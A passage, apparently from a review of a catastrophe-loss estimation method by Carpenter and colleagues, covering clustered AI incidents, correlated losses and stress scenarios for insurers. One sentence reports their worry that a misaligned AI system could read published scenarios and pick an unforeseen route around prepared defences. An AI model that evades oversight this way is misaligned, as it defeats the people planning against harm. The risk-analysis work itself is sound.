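The model also assumes catastrophes occur independently, although Carpenter and colleagues expect real ones to cluster and spread from one sector to another. Expected losses can still be added together if events share a cause, but the chance of several happening together can't be calculated from their separate probabilities alone. Carpenter and colleagues also see a problem with publishing the stories, because a misaligned AI system might avoid the plans people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined.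 They suggest keeping some stories private, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

The method seems most useful as a source of stress scenarios. Writers could describe one software flaw that affects all five developers in the same week, and the underwriters would have to estimate the cost of the incidents together instead of adding up five separate estimates.
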